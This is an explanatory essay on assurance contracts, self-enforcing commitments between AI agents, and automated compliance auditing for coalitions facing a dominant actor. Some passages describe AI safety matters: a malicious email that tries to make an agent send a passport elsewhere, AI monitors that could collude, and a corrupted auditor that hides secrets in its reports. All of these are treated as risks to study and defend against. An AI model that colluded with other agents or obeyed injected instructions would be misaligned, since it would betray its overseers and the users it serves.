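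A newer experiment more closely resembles a coalition that needs only some of its members. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* reports the results, which Tabarrok, Cason and Zubrickas published in 2026. Participants owned assets that were worth more together, like adjoining plots of land, and chose in each round whether to accept an offer. The sale went through only if enough owners accepted, and holdouts could earn more than sellers. In the second half of the sessions, groups with a refund bonus met the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one, and total sales were 35% higher. This is roughly what the indifference condition predicts for a modest bonus.

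In some experiments, refunds made only a modest difference. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) gave people some return on their contributions even below the threshold, and more above it. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and an automatic refund raised contributions only slightly. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) asked 3,000 households to donate to a university campaign. Promising a refund if the campaign failed raised contributions by 20%, while announcing that it already had 67% of its target, instead of 10%, raised them nearly sixfold. A coalition organiser with a limited budget might therefore do better to sign up a few large members first than to offer everyone a bonus.

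The students in Cason and colleagues' study also had no opponent trying to make their campaigns fail, and they pledged small sums that the software collected automatically. The bonus results are decent evidence about fundraising but much weaker evidence about strikes or defensive alliances.

### Threshold pledges outside the laboratory

American states have been building a large assurance contract, the National Popular Vote compact, since Maryland joined in 2007. Member states promise to give their electoral votes to whichever presidential candidate wins the most votes nationwide, but only once the members have 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. Virginia's governor signed the compact into law in April 2026, as Lopez (2026) reported in *Virginia joins a national effort*. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia now belong, with 222 votes, according to National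 Popular Vote (2026), the group that campaigns for the compact. The group sees a path to the remaining 48 votes in 2027 because Democrats won full control of five more state governments in November 2026, and those states have a total of 61 votes.

The threshold means no state has to give away its votes alone, but legislatures that dislike the goal still haven't joined. All the current members voted for the Democratic candidate in 2024, and the compact has taken almost 20 years to get this far. Members can withdraw, though not in the last months before a new presidential term, so the compact could reach 270 electoral votes and later fall below that number.

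Treaties use thresholds too, and their history suggests that who counts towards *K* matters as much as how many. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. Thirty years later it still isn't in force, because any one of the 44 can block it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed any 50 countries and came into force in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A coalition that needs a particular member will often have to offer it concessions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to cover 55% of that group's emissions. Once the United States had refused, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a great deal of bargaining power.

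AI companies have discussed joint pledges a good deal in 2026. Like members of a coalition against a dominant actor, they fear acting alone, though they are rivals rather than allies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had unilaterally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

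A conditional commitment is the obvious alternative, and some AI companies and employees have since called for something like one. In June, Anthropic asked for a mechanism that would let leading firms halt together, according to The US News' *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high*. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which cites the pressure on each company not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for jointly pacing AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A day after that report, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful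 CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

These were requests, discussions and endorsements. An assurance contract would have to name the companies that must sign, the work they would stop and the date the duty begins. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the industry's proposals depend on collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", but it remains one company's policy, and Anthropic had already revised it four times since February. A refund bonus wouldn't help much, because a company loses little by signing a pause that never takes effect. The danger is that a rival signs but secretly carries on after the pause begins.

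### Paying for the bonus, and defending it

In the ten-member example, the organiser has to be able to pay up to nine bonuses, or 1.8 in total. *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a guide from the open-source funding platform Gitcoin, suggests taking the money from sponsors or an organisation's treasury. A commercial organiser can recover it through a markup, as in the experiment, but a coalition against a dominant actor may have nothing to sell. If the members have to fund the bonus themselves, they face a smaller version of the problem the bonus was meant to solve.

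Offering a bonus may persuade people that a project is good. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that organisers of strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them.

A dominant actor can make the bonus much more expensive. Suppose it takes 1 from everyone who signs a failed contract. A member who expects failure now gets −0.8 by signing, so the bonus no longer makes signing worthwhile. To make it worthwhile again, the organiser would have to offer more than 1 each and be ready to pay out more than 9 in total. Keeping the signers' names secret until the threshold is reached would be cheaper. The organiser could still publish a running total, but members would lose some of the encouragement of seeing who has already joined.

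The dominant actor can also try to drain the bonus pool by making contracts fail. When all ten members must sign, it needs only one to refuse. If the other nine sign, the member who refuses gives up a net gain of 1, and the organiser pays the nine signers 1.8 in total. An organiser with a reserve of 9 could afford five such failures. If *K* = 6, the dominant actor would need five members to refuse. It might pay them to do so through conditional bribes, which raise separate problems.

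Fake signers could drain the pool faster. If each signature earns a fixed bonus, one person with 50 identities can collect 50 bonuses. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) describes a version in which the organiser sets aside a fixed pool, *B*, and someone who pledged *x* out of a total of *T* gets *Bx*/*T* if the campaign fails. Fake pledges then take bonus money from honest signers but can't increase the organiser's bill. *B* must stay below the project's net value, or no stable set of pledges exists.

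Requiring the money upfront is another defence. Suppose an opponent pledges 250 towards a target of 300, hoping to collect a 20% bonus of 50 when the campaign fails. If the real members find the last 50, the opponent has paid for most of the coalition's project. A commenter in *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund*, a forum discussion, suspects that finding campaigns that are safe to exploit would take effort in proportion to the bonus. If so, ordinary bonus hunters are less of a worry, but a dominant actor that controls an essential member doesn't have to guess which campaigns will fail.

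### What AI could add

An ordinary assurance contract has one threshold for everybody, but people differ in how many others they need to join them. Suppose five firms consider leaving a dominant supplier. A and B will each leave if at least two others do, C and D if at least three others do, and E only if five others do. If the firms wait for each other to announce, none will leave, because none is willing to go first. A program that knows all five conditions can start with the whole group and remove any firm whose condition fails. It removes E, which has only four possible partners. The remaining firms each have three partners, which meets all their conditions, so they can leave together.

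The program for this could be a few lines long. AI would be useful for finding out the conditions, by interviewing each firm in confidence and turning "we'd do it if the big ones did" into a precise condition. Firms could still lie. If C claimed to need four partners, hoping the others would go ahead without it, the program would strike out C, then D, then A and B, leaving no coalition.

AI could also help an organiser choose a threshold and bonus by predicting how much each person values the project, as *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* suggests. It could also make mass outreach cheap. Cason and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's advice to ask the surest donors first, then show their names to the doubtful ones, and finally ask even those who seem sure to refuse. An AI could follow that order for a million people. It could also check identities by comparing documents and looking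 for accounts that behave alike, although a capable opponent would use AI to make its fake signers more convincing.

The experiments by Cason and colleagues don't test any of these additions. Their thresholds were the same for everyone, all the participants were real students, and nobody had to persuade them to turn up. A useful trial would give some groups an AI organiser, give others a fixed contract, and pay an opponent to try to make both fail.

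### Pledging money and pledging action

All the laboratory results above concern pledges of money or property, which an organiser can collect as soon as a campaign reaches its threshold. A third party can hold money in escrow until the conditions are met. It then doesn't matter whether a signer is brave, honest or even real, because the money is worth the same whoever deposited it.

Nobody can put a strike, a boycott or a refusal to obey orders in escrow. If a pledge to strike takes effect at 1,000 signatures, all 1,000 workers still have to decide whether to walk out. Each may wonder how many of the others signed sincerely, so the fear of acting alone, which the pledge was meant to remove, returns. Fake signers do the most harm in this kind of pledge. If a strike needs 1,000 people and 300 of the signers don't exist, the pledge takes effect with only 700 real workers and the strike will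 fail.

Members could put down a deposit and lose it if they don't act. In the earlier example, where acting costs 2, a signer who thinks the others can succeed without them saves 2 by not acting, so the deposit has to be more than 2. If the dominant actor threatens to take another 5 from everyone who acts, the deposit has to be more than 7. Members of a coalition against a richer opponent may not have that much to spare, and someone still has to check who acted before returning the money.

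## Can AI agents make promises that they cannot break?

A deposit makes a promise expensive to break, but a member who can afford the loss can still break it. Members can make a stronger promise by handing the decision to software. The member's AI delegate submits a program that acts when the time comes, and neither the member nor the delegate can intervene. An agreement written as code that carries out its own terms is called a self-executing contract, or smart contract. For a coalition, the code has to work out what happens when each member's promise depends on everyone else's, and it has to control whatever the members promised.

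### "I will if you will"

Suppose two firms each promise to leave a dominant supplier if the other does. They keep their promises whether both leave or both stay, so the promises don't determine which will happen.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives an example of two commitments that cannot both be kept. Two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, so each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's.

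They solve this by making each promise depend on the text of the other promise, not on the action it produces. Suppose one shop posts a price of $500, the other posts $450, and both promise to match any lower posted price. Each shop can work out its price from the number in the other's advert, so both sell at $450. Every pair of permitted adverts then leads to exactly one pair of prices.

The five firms that gave their conditions to one central program also avoided the problem, but they had to trust whoever ran it. Without a central program, each member needs a program that can deal directly with the other members' programs.

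### Programs that read each other

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two coalition members each choose whether to cooperate, by keeping to a boycott, or to defect, by breaking it. With commonly used payoffs, each member gets:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other member does, so both defect and get 1, although they could have had 3.

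In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the game in which the players submit programs, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once and there are no courts, deposits or reputations.

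It is also very fragile. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, two communities that write slightly different versions of this program will defect on each other, even if the only difference is an extra comment in the code. A coalition can reduce the problem by circulating one agreed text, but would have to repeat this after every software update.

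*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes an alternative in which each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true. The system can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate, and both will find the proof and do so.

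*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of such programs, with limits on proof length, into a form that a computer can check. The programs' practical weakness is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what the other does. If both members submit this program, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each simulated program also has a chance ε of cooperating outright, so the chain always ends. With ε at 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, and each program before it copies the one it simulated,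 so both members cooperate.

This program runs the other's code without having to analyze it, so differences in how the code is written don't matter. But it sometimes cooperates with a defector. A program that always defects gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is far below the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperating fully is the best reply as long as ε is no more than a third. Members can also use different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other.

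### How much conditional commitments can achieve

Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game, such commitments can in theory make any achievable outcome stable as long as it gives each player at least the payoff that the other cannot push them below. This includes lotteries over outcomes. A single set of commitment devices works for all of these outcomes, and each player remains free to make no commitment. The result extends to larger groups if the members can coordinate their punishment of a defector.

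The theorem gives no reason to expect a fair outcome. In the boycott game, neither member can be forced to accept a payoff below 1, so conditional commitments can sustain 3 each, but also barely more than 1 for one member and about 4.3 for the other. The unequal split may favour whoever commits first. Mutual defection also remains stable. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one, so the two have to talk first. Even with perfect commitment technology, a coalition would need a mediator, or something similar, to choose the contract.

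### From two members to ten

Oesterheld's program may never finish running when there are three or more players. If each program simulates all the others, one simulation starts several more, producing what Cooper and colleagues call a "hydra". With ten members and ε at 5%, each program starts 8.55 simulations on average, so the fifth level has an average of more than 45,000. To guarantee that the process ends, each program would have to cooperate outright at least eight-ninths of the time, which would make it very easy to exploit.

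Simulating one randomly chosen partner doesn't always work either. If agent A simulates B and sees B defect, B may just be punishing C, so A can't tell whether to punish B or C.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε, and this count sets how many levels of simulation to run. A simulated program receives the list with some of the first entries removed, so its count is always lower and the process has to stop. The programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to players with private information, whose programs can be written to reveal it only if the other programs meet certain terms.

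Programs that read each other can also handle a threshold better than an ordinary assurance contract, which leaves it unclear who should contribute. Take the earlier coalition of ten that needs six contributors, where success is worth 3 to everyone and contributing costs 2. All ten members could submit this rule: "If all ten programs contain this rule, choose six members by lottery to contribute. Otherwise, contribute nothing." Each member expects to gain 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.8. A member who submits anything else gets 0 because the other nine contribute nothing, so nobody wants to free-ride.

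The lottery doesn't need a trusted organiser. In a method that Kalai and colleagues use for two players, each player secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, and the program adds the numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The method also works for ten players. As long as one player picks at random and nobody else knows that number in advance, the others can't rig the result.

Under this rule, one refusal stops the whole coalition. If the members relax it so that nine are enough, the one who stays out gets 3, while the nine who take part expect about 1.67 each, so everyone would rather be the one outside. Each further refusal the rule tolerates allows another free-rider. Code can enforce whichever number the coalition chooses, but the members must decide how much free-riding to accept so that the coalition can survive a few refusals.

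### Contracts between language models

These theories assume that the players choose their programs well. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can negotiate useful contracts for themselves. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue, and use a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has a few green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing.

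The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but in the main version of the game these promises aren't binding. Without a contract, the models broke 32% of them on average. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94%, though some of these players had simply run out of chips. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three contracts before the first move:

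| Contract | What the players agreed | How the game enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded trading | Which squares each would pay for on the other's behalf | Software moved the chip automatically, and a player who didn't have it scored 0 |
| Plain-language trading | The same | A judge model reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the deal covered the move |
| Coded points | How many of its 20 points for finishing each would give the other | Software moved the points at the end |

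Six models played on 80 boards, each against a copy of itself. On 20 boards each player could reach the goal alone, on 20 each needed the other, and on 40 only one needed help. Coded trading contracts raised the players' joint score from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with plain-language contracts.

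Plain-language and coded trading contracts both covered about 2.6 of the four squares that the two players together needed per game, so the players still had to trade for the rest. With plain-language contracts, they proposed about half as many further trades (1.4 per game instead of 3.0). When they refused a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under coded contracts. The models seem to have acted as if a vague agreement settled more than it did. A coalition that relies on an informal memorandum could make the same mistake.

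On the boards where only one player needed help, coded trading contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's, so a large member that could manage alone has little reason to sign one. A points contract lets the weaker player offer points for help, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained 7.4 points on average from the terms. This is probably closer to how a large hospital would bargain with a small one.

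CT-Bench has only two players, which are copies of the same model and play each other once. Most models played each board only once under each type of contract. All six models date from 2025, and current ones may well write better contracts. The game's software enforced every coded contract perfectly, so the results show how useful enforcement is once it exists.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps. It tested six models against each other, as well as against copies of themselves, in four games, including one with three players. Without any mechanism to encourage cooperation, every model defected throughout. The study compared four such mechanisms: repeating the game, showing players' past behaviour, letting players hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do. Contracts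 and mediators worked best. In the three-player game, each player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but a lone free-rider gets 2. Free-riding always gains a player 0.5, so a contract that fines free-riders more than that removes the temptation.

Repetition was much less effective when players met different partners. This is evidence against relying on reputation in coalitions of strangers, and in favour of binding contracts.

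### Can one AI agent read another?

In a program equilibrium, the players have to understand each other's programs, or at least run them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly in about 88% of cases, and in 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

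At 88% accuracy, a coalition member who reads nine partners' programs will judge all nine correctly only about a third of the time, if errors are independent. Newer models should do better, but a partner who wants to deceive will write code that is harder to judge than the strategies in this test, which came from a public library.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied deception. Agents built on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, then revised them after seeing their opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to deceive where it helped. These agents wrote programs that feinted and tried to exploit their opponents, but didn't score much better than them. That is mildly reassuring, although every agent used the same model, so no deceiver was more capable than its target.

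The code in these experiments was a short program that an agent had written, not the agent itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because an agent cannot interpret the millions of numbers or more that make up another agent's neural network. The paper proposes that agents write their strategies as readable code and use language models to interpret it. An AI delegate could do this for a coalition, but its partners would need some assurance that it would follow the code it showed them.

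Even partial information about each other may help AI agents cooperate. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that could learn more about each other could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged as successful programs spread. The researchers regard this as a danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work could collude instead. Coalition members face a similar risk, because delegates that understand each other well could strike deals at the members' expense.

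### A gate that checks every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, avoid the need to understand the agent at all. They put it behind a gate, called the Airlock, that checks each action before it happens:

1. The parties sign a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal and usually a deadline.
2. The Airlock takes custody of whatever the contract protects, such as money or documents. The agent can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools.
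3. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that doing so can't break a clause.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the action goes ahead. If not, nothing happens and the agent gets an error message.
5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the payment. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock returns the money.

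The Airlock, not the agent, decides what the proof must show. Let *s* be the current state of affairs and *i* the agent's request. D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that the tool could lead from *s* to *s*′, and C(*s*′) means that *s*′ satisfies every clause. The main part of what the agent must prove is

D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ C(*s*′)

for every possible *s*′, and for every permitted *s* that fits what the agent can see. In other words, even the worst possible result must be within the contract. Suppose an agent has a travel budget of €2,000 and has already committed €1,150. It can't book a hotel for €800 if the fee could be as much as €60, because the total might reach €2,010. It can book one for €780.

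In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a travel agency's AI arranges a family's trip. The contract says that hotels must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and that the family's passport may go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, a malicious email tells it to send the passport to a different address. Both attempts fail because no valid proof exists for either action, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or the trick.

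A coalition could protect a strike fund this way. The clauses might allow payments only to members on an agreed list, up to a weekly limit. If the dominant actor took over the AI that manages the fund, the AI still couldn't send the money anywhere else.

Members would instead have to trust that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock's own routine actions respect the clauses, and that the software runs as written. Members can check remotely that the software runs as written if the Airlock runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip.

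Some clauses also need a judgement, such as whether a member is really on strike. The parties can appoint an expert to decide, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write evidence to mislead such a model.

Ciliberto and colleagues' guarantees are mathematical theorems, and nobody has yet tested the system in practice. The theorems cover one agent under one contract, so a coalition of ten would need further work. Because AI systems have become good at writing formal proofs, the harder problem is probably writing a contract that means what its signers intended. The researchers give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require the dates to match. They also warn that binding contracts can make threats more credible and support harmful schemes.

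The Airlock is also much better at preventing actions than at causing them, because an agent that does nothing breaks no clause. If a member has promised £40,000 but hasn't yet handed it over, the Airlock can't make the member's delegate pay. The promise can't become unbreakable until the money is inside the Airlock.

### The limits of code

A program can guarantee only what it controls, and money is the easiest case. For data, a program can hold back the key to an encrypted file until enough members have released their own keys, but it can't take the file back once others have copied it. It can also grant or cut off access to shared computers, unless someone with physical control of the machines overrides it. The ten hospitals could therefore bind themselves to fund the new software and share the data needed to build it, but they couldn't guarantee that their doctors would use it, because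 code can't compel physical or political action.

Promises by the dominant actor are harder still. Coase's work on bargaining suggests that people who can negotiate easily should be able to agree on a way to avoid any wasteful conflict. If this also held in politics, rulers and subjects would always find a deal that suits both. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which the ruler takes 40 and the people keep 60. If people could rely on keeping what they earn, they would invest more and produce 150. They could then pay the ruler 60 and keep 90, leaving both sides better off.

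But once they have invested, the ruler can take 100 and leave them 50. They expect this, so they don't invest. Paying the ruler to give up power fails similarly, because the people can refuse to pay afterwards. The economist Daron Acemoglu calls this the problem with a "political Coase theorem". Krier summarises that nobody outside can enforce a contract with the sovereign.

A self-executing contract can enforce a promise when no outside enforcer exists, but it depends on the machines that run it. A government that controls the police, the electricity supply and the data centres can stop the program or seize what it holds. Proofs about the software can't prevent this, because they assume that it runs as written. A company that wants to dominate its customers is easier to bind, as long as it still has to obey the courts.

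Krier's proposed remedies are public records and automated audits of government, but these only produce information. Somebody has to act on it, and people who must confront a ruler together are again afraid of acting alone.

The dominant actor could make its promise more credible by placing a deposit beyond its reach, perhaps with a program that runs in several other countries. In the example, the ruler gains 40 by breaking the deal, so the deposit would have to be more than 40. An actor that hopes to control everyone else permanently has far more to gain and is unlikely to deposit enough to stop itself.

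## Can compliance be checked automatically without exposing members' secrets?

A self-executing contract can return deposits to the members who kept their word and withhold the rest, but something has to tell it who kept their word. A coalition would mostly want to know whether:

- each member delivered the money or computing power it promised;
- each member stayed within agreed limits, such as buying nothing new from the dominant supplier;
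- any member has made a secret deal with the opponent.

A bank statement can settle a question about money, for example by proving that a payment happened, and the coalition can test a member's computing power by sending the member some work and timing the answer. Software can also monitor whether members keep to limits, as some rental-pricing software does for landlords. Secret deals are much harder to check, because no document can prove that a member hasn't made one.

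*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for treaties. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared activities follow the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. In the same way, a hospital could show an auditor all its files and still have an unwritten agreement with the supplier for a discount.

### How good the checks have to be

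Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection, *p*, times the penalty, *F*, is more than the gain, *G*:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose the supplier secretly offers one of the ten hospitals a discount worth £100,000 to stall the joint project. If the coalition detects a quarter of such deals, the penalty has to be more than £400,000 to deter the hospital. If it detects 80%, the penalty only has to be more than £125,000. Deposits also have to be larger when detection is less likely. In the earlier example where the dominant actor threatens everyone who acts, the deposit had to be more than 7. It would have to be more than 14 if the checks caught only half of those who broke their promise.

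Checking often can make up for weak checks. If each monthly check has a 10% chance of spotting a continuing violation, and the checks are independent, the chance of catching it within a year is 72%. AI should make frequent checking cheap. But the checks aren't independent if the member keeps the evidence somewhere the auditor never looks, and repeating them then doesn't help.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If a check wrongly accuses an honest member 1% of the time, a coalition of 100 honest members has a 63% chance of at least one false accusation in every round (1 − 0.99^100). With monthly rounds, it should expect about 12 false accusations a year. If one of the 100 is cheating and the check catches cheats 90% of the time, each round produces an average of 0.9 correct accusations and 0.99 false ones, so an accused member is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

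False alarms weaken deterrence because honest members sometimes pay the penalty too. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *F* > *G*. False alarms also make membership expensive. With a £400,000 penalty and a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest hospital loses £4,000 per check on average. With monthly checks, that is £48,000 a year, more than the £40,000 it promised to the project.

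The coalition can reduce false accusations by having a different auditor re-examine anyone the first one flags. If both have a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of wrongly punishing at least one of 100 honest members falls from 63% to about 1% per round. The coalition will also miss more cheats, because if each auditor catches 90% of them, only 81% will be caught by both. These figures assume the auditors make unrelated mistakes, but two auditors built on the same AI model will probably misread the same documents.

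There is little published evidence on how accurate AI auditors are. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether AI agents obey the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, in settings such as airline customer service and access to clinical data. With correct labels for the kinds of data involved, the monitor stopped every attack and raised no false alarms. When 10% of the labels were wrong, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the monitor wrongly flagged up to 16% of legitimate behaviour. At a 16% false-alarm rate, a group of ten honest hospitals would have an 83% chance of at least one false accusation per round.

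The researchers added those errors deliberately, so the figures don't show how often a current model would mislabel real records. They do suggest that applying the rules is easier than reading the evidence, and that an auditor is about as reliable as its reading. There is even less evidence about AI judges. The nearest figure comes from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, in which o4-mini was 88% accurate at predicting whether a program would cooperate. That accuracy would be far too low for a judge that can take £400,000 from a hospital.

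### Why inspection can be dangerous

Even a perfectly accurate inspection can harm the member that agrees to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors in.

In their model, one state can arm secretly while another monitors it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ in each period. Monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded with probability τ. Let *S* be the most that the deal can offer as a reward for complying, and *W* how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if its rival ended the deal. Ignoring the discounting of future payoffs, the state will comply only if

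[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*W* − *k*

The left side is the deterrence condition again, with the loss of the deal as the penalty. The rival finds out either because the weapons appear or because monitoring catches the attempt. A more decisive weapon requires more intrusive inspections. With λ = 0.1, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10, monitoring has to catch at least 22% of attempts if *W* is 40, and at least 67% if *W* is 80.

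Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, the state that sent them may prefer attacking to keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, even with imperfect monitoring. When monitoring reveals more, one side can need more inspection than the other can safely allow, and then no deal is possible.

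They find this trade-off in cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

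Members of a coalition are allies, so they have less reason than rival states to exploit what they learn about each other, but a leak to the opponent could still harm them. For example, a hospital's accounts show how many months it could survive a price rise. If the supplier obtained the members' accounts, perhaps through an infiltrator, it would know which hospital to put pressure on first. Coe and Vaynman's model also leaves out false alarms, which are a problem in real inspections, although it does allow for missed cheating.

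Better technology doesn't necessarily ease the trade-off. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's account to AI and points out that software that detects violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. For example, a series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected party must also worry about what future AI systems could infer from data that the inspectors keep. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the answer about compliance can be technically separated from all other information, and the inspected party can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. In his view, nobody has yet proved that this can be done for large AI data centres when the opponent is a state.

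### The AI auditor

An AI auditor is an attempt to build such a filter. It reads everything but reports almost nothing. For the hospitals, an audit might go like this:

1. The members agree on the questions and the permitted answers. One question might be whether a hospital has signed anything with the supplier since 1 March, and the auditor may answer only "yes", "no" or "can't tell".
2. They load the auditor, a particular AI model with fixed instructions, into a secure enclave. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running, and every member checks it. This is known as remote attestation.
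3. The hospital sends its records to the enclave in encrypted form. The auditor reads them and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
4. The auditor gives its answers to both the hospital and the coalition, and nothing else leaves the enclave.
5. The enclave deletes the records and the auditor's notes.

Restricting an auditor to fixed answers limits how much it can leak. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 20 questions a week reveal at most 1,040 bits in a year, about as much as 130 characters of plain text. A written report of a few pages could reveal far more, including secrets that a corrupted auditor had hidden in the wording. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, an automated safety review, similarly discloses only predefined signals, according to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026).

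Limiting how much information is revealed doesn't make it harmless, because a single bit may show that a hospital is about to run out of money. The same paper argues that limits on outputs aren't enough, and that users should be able to inspect every disclosure themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI systems cross-examine each other, accurate transcripts can give away a lot as they accumulate, and so can the fact that one side broke off the exchange. A coalition would need to budget its questions over the life of the agreement, and to count "can't tell" as an answer.

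A member can still give the auditor forged or incomplete records. An AI can compare a hospital's contracts with its payments, emails and meeting notes much faster than a person could, and a forger would have to make all of them consistent to escape detection. But the AI can't find a deal that left no trace in any of these records.

### Provable forgetting

The clearest difference between an AI auditor and a human one is that the AI's memory of what it has read can be deleted. An accountant who has seen a member's books can promise not to use what they contain, but can't choose to forget it.

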